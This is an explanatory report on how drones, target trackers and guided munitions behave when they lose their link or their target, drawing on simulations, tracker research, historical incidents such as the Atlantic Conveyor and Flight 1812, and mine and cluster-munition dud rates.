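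Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) tested predictable lost-link routes for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*. Five pairs of working controllers handled simulated traffic around Oakland, California, in runs of about 30 minutes. The researchers added lost-link routes to the published arrival and departure procedures that crewed aircraft use. In 12 of the 15 scenarios, one or two drones lost their links and followed these routes to a landing. Afterwards, the controllers ranked the situations from easiest (1) to hardest (7).

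| What happened | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| No drone lost its link | 1.0 |
| An arriving drone continued its planned approach | 2.8 |
| A departing drone returned directly | 3.5 |
| A departing drone made one holding turn, then returned | 3.9 |
| A drone passing through diverted to another airport | 5.2 |
| Two drones lost their links, one arriving and one departing | 5.4 |
| An arriving drone landed against the flow of traffic | 6.2 |

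In the hardest case, the drone's flight plan suited the forecast wind, but after the drone lost its link, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its landing direction. Nobody could update the drone's plan, so it approached against the other traffic. About 20 aircraft took off per run instead of about 26, apparently because controllers held back departures to make room.

The evidence on holding turns is mixed. A turn gives controllers more time to prepare for the drone's return, but they ranked it slightly harder than a direct return. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow five times in runs with a holding turn and eight times in runs without one, which is too few cases to show that the turn helped.

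All ten controllers in the test said that published procedures were a workable way of telling them what a drone would do after losing its control link. The test was fairly easy, though, because only that link failed. The drones' pilots could still talk to the controllers, who rarely looked up the procedures because they could ask the pilots instead.

### When an aircraft doesn't follow its plan

A published route helps only if the aircraft flies it. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if this happened, but it veered north-west, away from the base, FlightGlobal reported.

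The helicopter flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. IEEE Spectrum reported that the operators needed about 30 minutes to regain control and that the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter.

The Navy said it had found a software anomaly that allowed the helicopter to depart from its programmed behaviour. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" contributed. The operators ended the incident by switching to a spare ground control station, which restored the link. Lost-link software is particularly prone to hidden faults of this kind because it seldom runs in normal flight.

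In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik, a jet-powered combat drone roughly the size of a fighter, over the Donetsk region of eastern Ukraine. Observers widely inferred that its operators had lost control and that Russia destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, but the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground. The public evidence doesn't establish what failed on board or which fallback the drone was supposed to follow. Shooting down a drone works as a last resort only if a fighter is close enough, as one was here.

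### Making a new plan after a fault

The simulated drone at Oakland landed against the traffic because its plan couldn't adjust to changes in the wind. Software that makes a new plan after a fault could avoid this kind of mistake if it gets the information it needs.

New Atlas' *Lockheed Martin drone makes mission-saving decisions on its own* describes a 2025 demonstration of decision-making software on a Stalker XE, a small winged drone. In response to a simulated fuel malfunction, the software gave the Stalker's task to another drone, an Alta X 2.0, then revised the mission plan. The Stalker returned safely to base. The software also shows a human supervisor how it reached its decisions.

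That is more flexible than anything in PX4's list, but the demonstration didn't test a lost link. A drone that had lost all its links couldn't hand over its task or explain its actions to a supervisor. In shared airspace, replanning may also leave a controller worse off if the drone switches from the route on file to a better one and can't report the change.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search-and-rescue swarm that combines replanning with fixed rules. Every drone carries a simple safety monitor on separate hardware, which rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed. More complex software uses these ratings to divide the work among the drones.

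The drones bid for tasks, and the lowest cost wins. For drone *i* and task *j*, the cost is

*J*ᵢⱼ = *w* × distance to the task + penalty,

where *w* sets how much distance counts. A healthy drone pays no penalty. A degraded one pays an infinite penalty for tasks that need agility, so it never wins them, but only a finite penalty for relaying radio messages. It can therefore still do something useful.

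The paper describes what should happen when one of a drone's motors loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and limits the drone's speed within 100 milliseconds. The other drones are notified of the fault within 200 milliseconds and agree to take over the damaged drone's search area within 500 milliseconds. The damaged drone becomes a radio relay.

The swarm's response to a lost link depends on which link is lost. If the swarm loses its ground station, the drones keep replanning among themselves. If a drone loses contact with the swarm, its monitor sends it back to base, and if its satellite position becomes too uncertain, it lands. PX4 uses the same kinds of fixed fallback. Drones need communication to replan together, so a drone that is completely cut off has to rely on what its designers stored on board. If the whole network fails, every drone heads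 home at once, each at its own preassigned altitude to reduce the risk of a collision.

The design aims for less than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that a flight computer fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails undetected once in 100 million. If the monitor catches a fraction *C* of the computer's failures, the target requires

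10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷,

so *C* must exceed 0.9991. In other words, the monitor may miss fewer than 9 failures in 10,000. This is a calculation about a proposed design, which the researchers have not yet built or flown.

It also assumes that the swarm's communication system fails far less often than once in 10,000 flight hours. Duplicate radios might make ordinary breakdowns that rare, but a jammer that covers both radios' frequencies can block both at once.

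## How a tracker loses a target and picks up the wrong one

The fallbacks described so far start when expected data, such as a heartbeat or a satellite position, stops arriving. A lost target is harder to detect because the camera or radar keeps delivering data, and software has to work out whether the target is still in it. To do this, the software keeps a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion.

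### From first detection to deletion

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes a common modern design. A detector finds the objects in each camera frame or radar scan, and a second program matches these detections to existing tracks. A detection that matches no track starts a tentative one. Because that detection might be noise, the software normally waits for several more matching detections before confirming the track. If noise produces a detection near a given spot in one frame out of ten, the chance of noise detections there in three consecutive frames is one in a thousand, provided the frames are independent.

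After confirmation, the software predicts where the object should be in each frame, looks for a detection near that point and corrects its estimate. Many trackers do this with a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. If the prediction has a standard error of 4 metres and the measurement 2 metres, the measurement gets 4²/(4² + 2²) = 80% of the weight.

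To handle partly hidden targets, the drone-video tracker in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) first matches the detections with the highest confidence. Confirmed tracks that are still unmatched and have not been lost for long can then match weaker detections, such as a car half covered by a tree. A weak match updates the track's position and size but not its stored record of the target's appearance, because otherwise the tracker would gradually learn to follow the tree.

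If no measurement matches a track, the tracker continues it by prediction alone, which is called coasting. After a set number of unmatched measurements, the software deletes the track. *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026) describes a test with three targets and a measurement every 0.2 seconds, in which the signal became too weak to use for four measurements in a row. Without coasting, the tracker missed all three targets each time, for a total of 12 misses. With coasting, the tracks lasted through three missing measurements and expired on the fourth, which reduced the total to three. Because the tracks had expired, the tracker gave the same three targets new identities when the signal returned.

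Reacquisition means finding an object again after its track was lost, or mistaking another object for it. If a weapon's tracker reacquires under the old identity, the operator's approval to attack passes to whatever object it has matched. Assigning a new identity may be safer, because the operator approved an attack on the old track and the software has no permission to attack an object it treats as different.

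The limit on misses has much the same trade-off as a link timeout. A tracker with a low limit drops a target that passes behind a lorry, while a higher limit gives it longer to find a lookalike. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) criticises most trackers for assuming that a target has left the scene as soon as it disappears, and lists incorrect engagement decisions among the possible results in military surveillance. The criticism is fair, but tracking for longer can also lead to such decisions.

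Trackers still often lose hidden objects. *GateTrace* (2026) tested how well three trackers recorded people's crossings in videos of crowds. They recorded 93% to 97% of the crossings by clearly visible people, but only 19% to 33% of those by people who were mostly hidden. The counting rule found 96% of the hidden crossings when it was given everyone's true position, so it doesn't explain the trackers' low scores. A stronger system recorded 78% of the hidden crossings.

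Coasting can also go wrong while the target is out of sight. *iSEE* (2026) describes a model that predicts where hidden objects are. In some of its examples, the predicted position moves the wrong way, moves while the target is still, or stays still while the target moves. Another model fails when the part of its memory assigned to the hidden target switches to a different object before the target reappears.

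### How fast the search area grows

Suppose a drone's camera loses sight of a vehicle. At that moment the tracker knows the vehicle's position with a standard error of σ₀ in each direction, and its velocity with a standard error of σᵥ. An error of 3 metres per second in velocity puts the prediction another 3 metres off every second. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so after *t* seconds

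σ² = σ₀² + σᵥ²*t*².

To find the vehicle again, the tracker searches a gate, here a circle around the predicted position. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ along each axis, the chance that the vehicle is more than a distance *r* from the prediction is exp(−*r*²/2σ²). Setting this to 5% gives *r*² = 5.99σ², so a gate with a radius of about 2.45σ has a 95% chance of containing the vehicle.

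Other vehicles may be inside the gate too. If λ of them are scattered at random over each unit of area, the chance that the gate contains at least one is

*P* = 1 − exp(−5.99πλσ²).

Suppose a tracker loses sight of its target when the uncertainty is σ₀ = 2 metres in position and σᵥ = 3 metres per second in velocity, in an area with 200 similar vehicles per square kilometre. After 2 seconds, the position variance σ² is 4 + 36 = 40 square metres, and the gate, the area where the tracker will accept a match, covers about 750 square metres. The probability *P* that the gate contains at least one similar vehicle is 14%. After 10 seconds, σ² is 904 square metres, the gate covers 17,000 square metres, and *P* is 97%.

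| Seconds out of sight | Gate radius | Chance of another vehicle in the gate | Chance that the vehicle nearest the prediction is the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 15 m | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 37 m | 58% | 22% |
| 10 | 74 m | 97% | 53% |

The last column assumes that the target is visible again and the tracker picks the vehicle closest to its prediction. The chance of error is then 2πλσ²/(1 + 2πλσ²), averaged over all the places the target might be and ignoring the edge of the gate. If the target is still hidden, for instance in a barn, every vehicle in the gate is a wrong one. A tracker that has to choose one will then make a mistake whenever the gate isn't empty, which is 97% of the time after 10 seconds.

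These figures assume that the tracker can't tell the vehicles apart, that the target holds a steady course and that the other vehicles are scattered at random. Colour and shape can help a lot in telling vehicles apart, but the other two assumptions are often too optimistic. If the target brakes steadily from 20 metres per second to a stop over those 10 seconds, it ends up 100 metres short of its predicted position. That puts it outside the 74-metre gate, which probably contains another vehicle.

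Military vehicles also travel in columns, so a target tends to have more neighbours than the average density suggests. If the vehicles are 50 metres apart, the ones in front of and behind the target enter the gate after about 7 seconds, even if the rest of the square kilometre is empty.

A wrong match after a long gap is also hard to undo. After 10 seconds the prediction has a standard error of 30 metres, so a Kalman filter gives 99.6% of the weight to a new measurement with an error of 2 metres. The track jumps to whichever vehicle the software has matched, and its calculated error falls from 30 metres to 2. Both changes are correct if that vehicle is the original target, but if it isn't, the tracker now has a precise position for the wrong vehicle and its uncertainty estimate doesn't reflect the mistake.

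### Confident about the wrong object

A tracker that follows one marked object through a video can switch to the wrong object even while the target stays in view. *When Trackers Fail* (Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in SAM3, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images and video. SAM3 outlines the target in each frame using a memory of earlier frames, then adds the result to that memory. If it is following a car and outlines the wrong one in a single frame, the wrong car enters its memory, which makes the same error more likely in the next frame.

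A fallback for a lost target needs a trigger, such as a deleted track or a drop in the tracker's confidence score. Neither has to happen when a tracker switches to the wrong target. If its memory is full of examples of the wrong car, it can match that car very well and report high confidence. A drone with target lock would then continue its dive toward the wrong car. A spoofed satellite receiver poses the same problem.

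The tracker can also drift onto the background. In tests where a four-legged robot watched a tiny drone, Lorite Mora and colleagues found that only 6% to 14% of the valid distance readings inside the drone's outline came from the drone itself. Most of the rest came from the background, so the median reading would have given the distance to the background.

The researchers therefore used the nearest well-supported group of readings and added checks before sending a position. Enough readings had to agree, the drone's apparent speed could not exceed 0.8 metres per second, and its apparent size had to fit its distance. On an earlier camera, similar checks cut the number of badly wrong positions from four to zero in 5,539 frames. The checks were less effective when the tracker locked onto objects in front of the drone. Even a tighter size check caught only 43 of 89 of these false locks, and it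 rejected 0.35% of good frames.

Speed checks catch sudden jumps but can miss gradual drift. *SatSAM2* (2025), which describes a tracker for satellite video, gives the example of a long, thin train in a blurry image. The tracker's outline slowly spreads past the ends of the train, and because it never jumps, the Kalman filter treats the spread as real movement.

Bundele and colleagues try to catch such errors with a separate model that processes both images and text. The model receives seven pictures, starting with two early views of the target. It has to locate the target in the latest picture before it classifies the tracker's box as right or wrong. If the box is wrong, another model proposes a new position or reports that the target isn't visible. The check runs while the target is hidden, after it reappears, or when SAM3's confidence starts to fluctuate, as it often does when the tracker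 switches to another object.

On two video benchmarks, this raised SAM3's score modestly, by 1.2 and 2.7 points. Checking every frame is slow, and a mistaken correction can ruin a good track, so the design skips the check whenever SAM3's confidence is above a threshold. As a result, a steady, confident lock on the wrong object goes unchecked, which would matter for a weapon.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends calibrating a detector's confidence so that, for example, about 90% of the detections scored at 90% are correct. Calibration makes a confidence threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether a correctly detected lorry is the same one the tracker was following.

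### How well trackers notice that a target has gone

A benchmark that scores only the frames with a visible target can't measure whether a tracker recognises that its target is gone. *UAUTrack* (2025), on tracking drones from video, uses a score called state accuracy that can. When the target is visible, the tracker's score is the overlap between its box and the true one, from 0 to 1. When the target is absent, the tracker gets 1 for reporting no target and 0 for reporting a box. Suppose the target is visible in 80% of frames and the average overlap in those frames is 0.7. A tracker that always draws a box scores 0.56 overall, and one that also recognises every absence scores 0.76.

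Even when the target is in view, a tracker can fail by reporting it absent or by reporting the wrong position. *Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (2026) gives results for DiDi, a set of videos chosen for their distracting lookalikes. The baseline tracker followed the target in 80.9% of frames and drifted to a wrong position in 10.0%, which was about half of the frames where it failed. An improved version reduced drift to 8.0% of frames, still half of its failures.

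A tracker makes far fewer false matches when it can report "no match yet". *ReWorld-Track* (2026) follows vehicles from one camera to another, with gaps when no camera sees them. With this option, 3.18% of its matches were false, compared with 30.27% without it. Both versions found 96% of the returning targets. The experimenters tuned this comparison on the test data, so the exact figures may be too favorable, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain an almost tenfold difference.

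In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle came back into view at 57.2 seconds, but the tracker waited for more evidence and accepted it at 58.0. That 0.8-second delay matters little for a traffic camera, but a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres in that time.

Newer test sets include many more disappearances. *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Cascaded Framework* (2025) describes MOSEv2, a set of 5,024 videos used in a 2025 competition, in which 62% of targets disappear and 50% reappear. Each target has an average of 13.6 similar objects around it. In another benchmark, from *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), video models must output "Warning" once each time a described object, such as a pink car, goes out of view. A weapon's software would similarly need to detect that its target had gone out of view before it could start a fallback.

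All of these tests used civilian footage or general video collections. They are of little use for estimating how often a particular weapon picks up the wrong target, because that depends on its sensor, its software and what else is nearby.

### Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

Missiles were reacquiring targets long before these trackers existed. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet anti-ship missile at a British carrier group. The missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies, and twelve people died.

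An Exocet missile flies most of the way with its radar off, calculating its position from its own motion, and turns the radar on near the target's expected position. Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, reconstructed the attack on the *Atlantic Conveyor* from logs, witnesses and the Board of Inquiry's report. A British frigate, HMS *Ambuscade*, detected the launch 22 miles away. The missiles covered about 10 miles a minute, and their radars would have come on about 5 miles from the target's expected position. A ship moving at 20 knots would travel roughly a kilometre between the launch and that point, so the missiles had to search an area.

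The British ships fired chaff, clouds of reflective material that produce false radar echoes. The British government told Parliament that the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W*, 1983).

Brooks, a former officer of *Ambuscade*, agrees that the missiles searched for a new target after flying through the ship's chaff. In this reconstruction, two large ships were then ahead of them. The carrier HMS *Hermes* had turned its bow towards the missiles to reflect less radar, while the *Atlantic Conveyor* was almost side-on. A lookout on *Hermes* described a missile coming towards the carrier and then suddenly veering into the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

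The Board of Inquiry found that *Hermes* had ordered the *Atlantic Conveyor* to turn onto a course of 040°, which exposed its side. But Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group, wrote in his memoir that the merchant ship's captain had ordered a turn to present the stern. Woodward also thought the pilots had probably fired at *Ambuscade*, while Brooks argues that they had chosen *Hermes*, the largest of the three ships on their radar.

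Nobody has established why *Hermes* gave that order. *Atlantic Conveyor*, a website about Brooks's research, considers whether the carrier was deliberately using the merchant ship as a decoy, which Woodward denied, but favours miscommunication as the explanation. A turn of 40 degrees to port would have put the ship on 130°, with its stern to the missiles, and somebody may have sent "040°" instead. This fits the numbers well but is conjecture, and The National Archives still keeps some of the inquiry's witness statements closed.

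### Jagvivek, 1988

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy jet fired an unarmed Harpoon anti-ship missile at a hulk during an exercise near Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* and killed a crewman. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988) quotes a Navy statement that the missile had passed close enough to the ship's path for its seeker to home in on the ship instead of the target.

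The Navy and the ship's captain disagreed about why the ship was there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The Navy said it had announced the exercise four days earlier and the *Jagvivek* was in restricted waters. The captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said the missile range had given the ship a course to steer and, 40 minutes before the impact, had told the crew they were clear of the danger area. Both accounts date from the day after the accident, when the Navy's inquiry had only begun.

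The missile's behaviour is undisputed. The jet fired from beyond visual range of both ships, and the seeker evidently could not tell a hulk from a crewed freighter. Safety depended on keeping λ, the density of other ships, at zero across several thousand square miles of ocean, so a single ship in that area was enough to make the firing unsafe.

### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, 2001

On 4 October 2001, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk crashed into the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. At the time, Ukrainian forces were firing air-defence missiles from Crimea at a target drone.

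The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in Russia and several other former Soviet countries, concluded that a missile from an S-200 battery near Feodosia had hit the airliner at 11,100 metres, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*. BreakingNews.ie reported that the head of the Russian state commission said the missile had travelled 154 miles (248 kilometres) in 220 seconds and exploded 15 yards above the airliner.

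Ukraine's military first denied responsibility. Eight days after the crash, the head of the country's Security Council said the cause could be an "unintentional hit by an S-200 missile", according to RFE/RL. The defence ministry later argued in court that a Ukrainian missile could not have brought the aircraft down, and in 2007 a Kyiv appeals court dismissed a claim by victims' relatives. Ukraine paid the families about $15 million without accepting legal responsibility. The 2007 ruling conflicts with the accident investigation, which is better evidence of what hit the aircraft. FlightGlobal also reported that investigators had found what appeared to be S-200 parts in the wreckage.

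The drone's fate is less clear. Aviation Safety Network says the missile missed it and homed in on the airliner. A short news item in StrategyPage (2001) says instead that the crews fired two missiles, that one destroyed the drone, and that the S-200 found no target, searched and picked up the airliner. It adds that the manufacturer said such retargeting was possible but was not supposed to happen.

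An S-200 missile homes on radar waves that a ground station bounces off the target, so the airliner was presumably in that station's beam in either case. But the two versions point to different faults. If the drone was still flying, the missile failed to stay on its target, and better tracking might have saved the airliner. If the drone had already been destroyed, the missile had no target left and needed a way to end its flight, such as destroying itself.

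## What a munition does when it has no target

Any guided weapon can end up flying with a live warhead and no target, as the S-200 missile that hit Flight 1812 may have done. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do in that case.

### Six options after a miss

A munition that loses its target can continue to the target's last known position. This makes sense against a bunker, which doesn't move. But a lorry driving at 15 metres a second will be 150 metres away after ten seconds, and the warhead will explode at the old position, endangering anyone there.

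A munition that has lost its target can also search again. This endangers anything in the search area that resembles the target, as happened to the *Atlantic Conveyor*. A torpedo that turns round to search may find the submarine that fired it.

Planners sometimes give a weapon a secondary target before launch. This shifts the danger to people near that target, where conditions may have changed since anyone last checked. For example, a bridge that was empty in photographs taken in the morning could be full of refugees by noon.

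A slow drone can climb away and wait, which gives its operator time to look again. A missile whose motor has burnt out can't do this for long, and a drone that runs out of power while waiting endangers whatever is below it.

A munition that crashes unarmed doesn't explode, but the impact can still do damage. A 150-kilogram missile hitting a roof at 300 metres a second has 6.75 megajoules of kinetic energy, about as much as 1.6 kilograms of TNT releases. The crash also leaves explosives for somebody to find, and perhaps a fairly intact weapon for enemy engineers to study.

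The last option is self-destruction. High in the air, this turns one heavy, live object into many lighter pieces, which can still injure people below or damage a nearby aircraft. On the ground, the explosion endangers anyone nearby when the timer runs out.

### How a munition arms itself and goes dead

Designers protect a weapon's own crew by keeping the small, sensitive detonator apart from the main charge until after launch. In a step called arming, forces that normally occur only in a launch, such as hard acceleration or rapid spin, then align the two.

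The M85, a bomblet that an artillery shell scatters over its target, shows how the steps depend on each other. The shell's spin and a ribbon trailing from the falling bomblet help release a slide that moves the detonator into place, which arms the bomblet. An impact fuze should then set the bomblet off when it lands. If the fuze fails, a delay mechanism should destroy the bomblet shortly afterwards.

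Arming is usually irreversible, so a missile that loses its target late in flight can crash unarmed only if its designers gave it a way to make the warhead safe again. A self-destruct timer may not help. If the timer runs for 60 seconds and the missile hits the ground after five, the warhead is still armed on impact.

A mine waits for its target, so it needs a different kind of ending. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), an international agreement on land mines, defines three:

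- A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition automatically.
- A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece.
- Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

Self-destruction needs a timer, a detonator and usually a power supply to work at the right moment. Self-deactivation happens because a component stops working, much as gravity lowers a railway signal's arm when the cable snaps. Each can serve as a backup for the other. If a mine uses one battery for everything and the battery runs down early, the mine can't destroy itself, but it can't detonate when someone passes either.

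A mine that has deactivated itself looks just like a live one, so farmers can't safely use the field and deminers have to treat every mine as live.

### Torpedoes that miss and mines that drift

The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". A torpedo that floats after its run would become a drifting mine, so designers can make it flood and sink.

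The convention also requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring. A mine can meet this requirement with a switch that keeps it armed only while the mooring cable is taut.

Unanchored mines must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". This rule is effectively a lost-link timeout, written before radio control was in general use. In a one-knot current, a mine that meets the rule can still drift 1.85 kilometres and hit a ship before it becomes harmless.

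The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines had large gaps. It applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined it, and countries without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible. According to the abstract of *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also leaves out modern mines triggered by a ship's magnetic field or other influence instead of by contact. The article still concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them as law.

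### The limits for 10,000 land mines

The 1996 protocol made the same idea a numerical requirement for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

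If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days. By day 120, no more than 10 may still work, but the other 990 can stay in the ground with their explosives inside.

The back-up therefore has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000 mines that failed to destroy themselves. In general, if a share *d* of the mines fails to self-destruct and the back-up fails in a share *b* of those, the limit requires

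*d* × *b* ≤ 0.001.

If the self-destruct mechanism leaves 10% of the mines, the maximum allowed, the back-up can fail no more than 1% of the time. A mechanism that left only 2% would allow a back-up that failed 5% of the time.

Two moderately reliable features are also much easier to test than one extremely reliable feature. To be 95% confident that a mechanism fails no more than once in 1,000 times, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. Testing the two features separately takes 29 trials without a failure for the one allowed to fail 10% of the time, and 299 for the one allowed to fail 1% of the time.

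This shortcut works only if the features fail independently. If one in 20 of the 1,000 mines that fail to self-destruct has a fault that also disables the back-up, that fault alone leaves 50 mines live, five times the limit. Testing each feature separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

The limits also have exceptions. They cover only activated mines, so a mine that never armed properly doesn't count towards either figure. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines don't need either feature if they are in a fenced, marked area that soldiers monitor, and the army either clears them before it leaves or hands the area to another force that takes over these duties. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". The protocol let countries postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

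### Dud rates on paper and in the field

Cluster munitions provide the best evidence of how well self-destruction works in combat. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases many smaller submunitions, and a dud is one that fails to explode. When Israel used the M85 submunition in southern Lebanon in 2006, many people considered it the best of its kind. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), written by a bomb-disposal specialist, a defence scientist and a policy adviser, compares that reputation with the duds left there.

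The table lists their results alongside several official figures. The British acceptance figure, for the shell that carries the M85, comes from a minister's answer in Hansard's *Cluster Munitions* (2003). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Questions and Answers* (2006) collected the figures for the American M77. The last row comes from *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, by Norwegian People's Aid, which clears such weapons and campaigns against them.

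| Submunition | Dud rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| M85 | Under 1% | Most published claims |
| M85 | At most 2% | British acceptance tests |
| M85 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% | Three strike sites in Lebanon |
| M77 | 5% | Pentagon report, 2005 |
| M77 | 5% to 10% | British military tests |
| M77 | 16% | Earlier Pentagon report to Congress |
| M77 | Up to 23% | US General Accounting Office, for some rockets |
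| M42 and M46 | At least 20% | Estimate from clearance work |

Shells that failed to open correctly probably did not inflate the M85 failure rates from Lebanon, because King and colleagues excluded those cases. Only the three sites had enough data for a firm figure, but the failure rate at the others was still clearly well above 1%.

The M85 failed so often partly because its impact fuze and self-destruct mechanism share the same arming sequence. Many of the duds had visible damage. Ejection from the shell had crimped the fuze, excessive spin had broken parts, or fragments from a nearby explosion had hit the bomblet. If the damage stopped the slide from moving, neither mechanism could work. Some bomblets had armed fully and still failed, which the report attributes to a faulty explosive component.

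Let *a* be the share of bomblets with a fault that disables both mechanisms. Among the rest, let the impact fuze fail in a share *q*, and let self-destruction fail in a share *s* of those. Then

dud rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)*qs*.

For example, with *a* = 9% and both *q* and *s* at 10%, the dud rate is 9.9%. A self-destruct mechanism that failed half as often would lower it only to 9.5%, because most of the duds never reach the point at which the mechanism matters.

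A weak self-destruct mechanism can go unnoticed in ordinary tests because they take place on hard ground, where the impact fuze works well. If that fuze fails in 1% of armed bomblets, only about ten in a test of 1,000 will rely on the self-destruct mechanism. In mud or thick vegetation, far more would rely on it. A larger propelling charge also increases the failure rate because it makes the shell spin faster.

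The M85 left a significantly smaller share of duds than American bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism. But it also differed from them in design, age, storage and manufacture, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from self-destruction.

Some advocates of the M85 used a much lower figure, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, on the theory that unarmed duds are harmless. Norwegian testers put unarmed duds into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling and transport. About 24% of all the duds exploded, and 19.4% of the M85s did, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate*. The tests didn't measure how often a dud explodes when a child picks it up, but they rule out treating unarmed munitions as safe.

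Even a low dud rate leaves many unexploded submunitions when an army fires enough of them. Norwegian People's Aid points out that British forces fired about 100,000 M85s at Basra in Iraq in 2003, so a 1% rate would have left 1,000 duds. The rate in Lebanon would have left about 10,000. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) compares two versions of an American missile, assuming a 10% failure rate for both. Firing 500 with a single warhead leaves 50 duds, while firing 500 that each carry 950 submunitions leaves 47,500.

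Governments still disagree about whether better mechanisms can solve this. The United States adopted a limit of 1% unexploded submunitions in 2008, but a 2017 policy essentially reversed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions*. Lithuania's withdrawal from the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions took effect in March 2025 (Humanity & Inclusion, 2026). Supporters of such withdrawals point to improved self-destruction, but Norwegian People's Aid says no new model changes the M85 findings. Evidence to the contrary would have to come from combat, because the M85 also did well in tests.

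The mine-clearance charity MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) says that at least 27 countries still have unexploded submunitions. Donors are also cutting funding for clearance. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) says that the end of US grants has reduced clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

### Calling off a loitering munition

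Unlike a mine or an artillery shell, a loitering munition has an operator who can call off the attack. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models that at least 16 countries had acquired. Manufacturers advertise that, for most loitering munitions, an operator authorises each strike, watches through a two-way link and can use an "abort/wave-off" function if conditions change.

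Letting the operator abort a dive is useful if, for instance, a civilian walks up to the target, but the link has to work and the operator has to react early enough. A drone that dives at 60 degrees and 30 metres a second, and can pull up at 20 metres per second squared, has a turn radius of 30²/20 = 45 metres. Levelling out from that angle takes half the radius in height, about 23 metres. If the operator's reaction and the radio delay together take one second, the drone drops another 26 metres. The operator therefore has to notice the civilian at least about 1.9 seconds before impact.

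The drone could still switch off its fuze at the last moment if designed to, but it would hit the ground at full speed with its explosives on board. After a successful wave-off, it must be able to try again, land or destroy itself. In a companion article, Bode and Watts report that current models that can target people can stay airborne for between 15 minutes and six hours, so an operator may have to choose within minutes.

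The catalogue can't show how reliable the abort function is in combat. Much of its information comes from manufacturers, who have an interest in stressing human control. Reliability matters a great deal because manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 models for use in populated areas.

### Przewodów, 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile exploded at a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The explosion killed the site's warehouse manager and a tractor driver, and destroyed a building and a weighbridge. Myrcha (2024), a secretary of state at Poland's justice ministry, told parliament that it was an air-defence missile.

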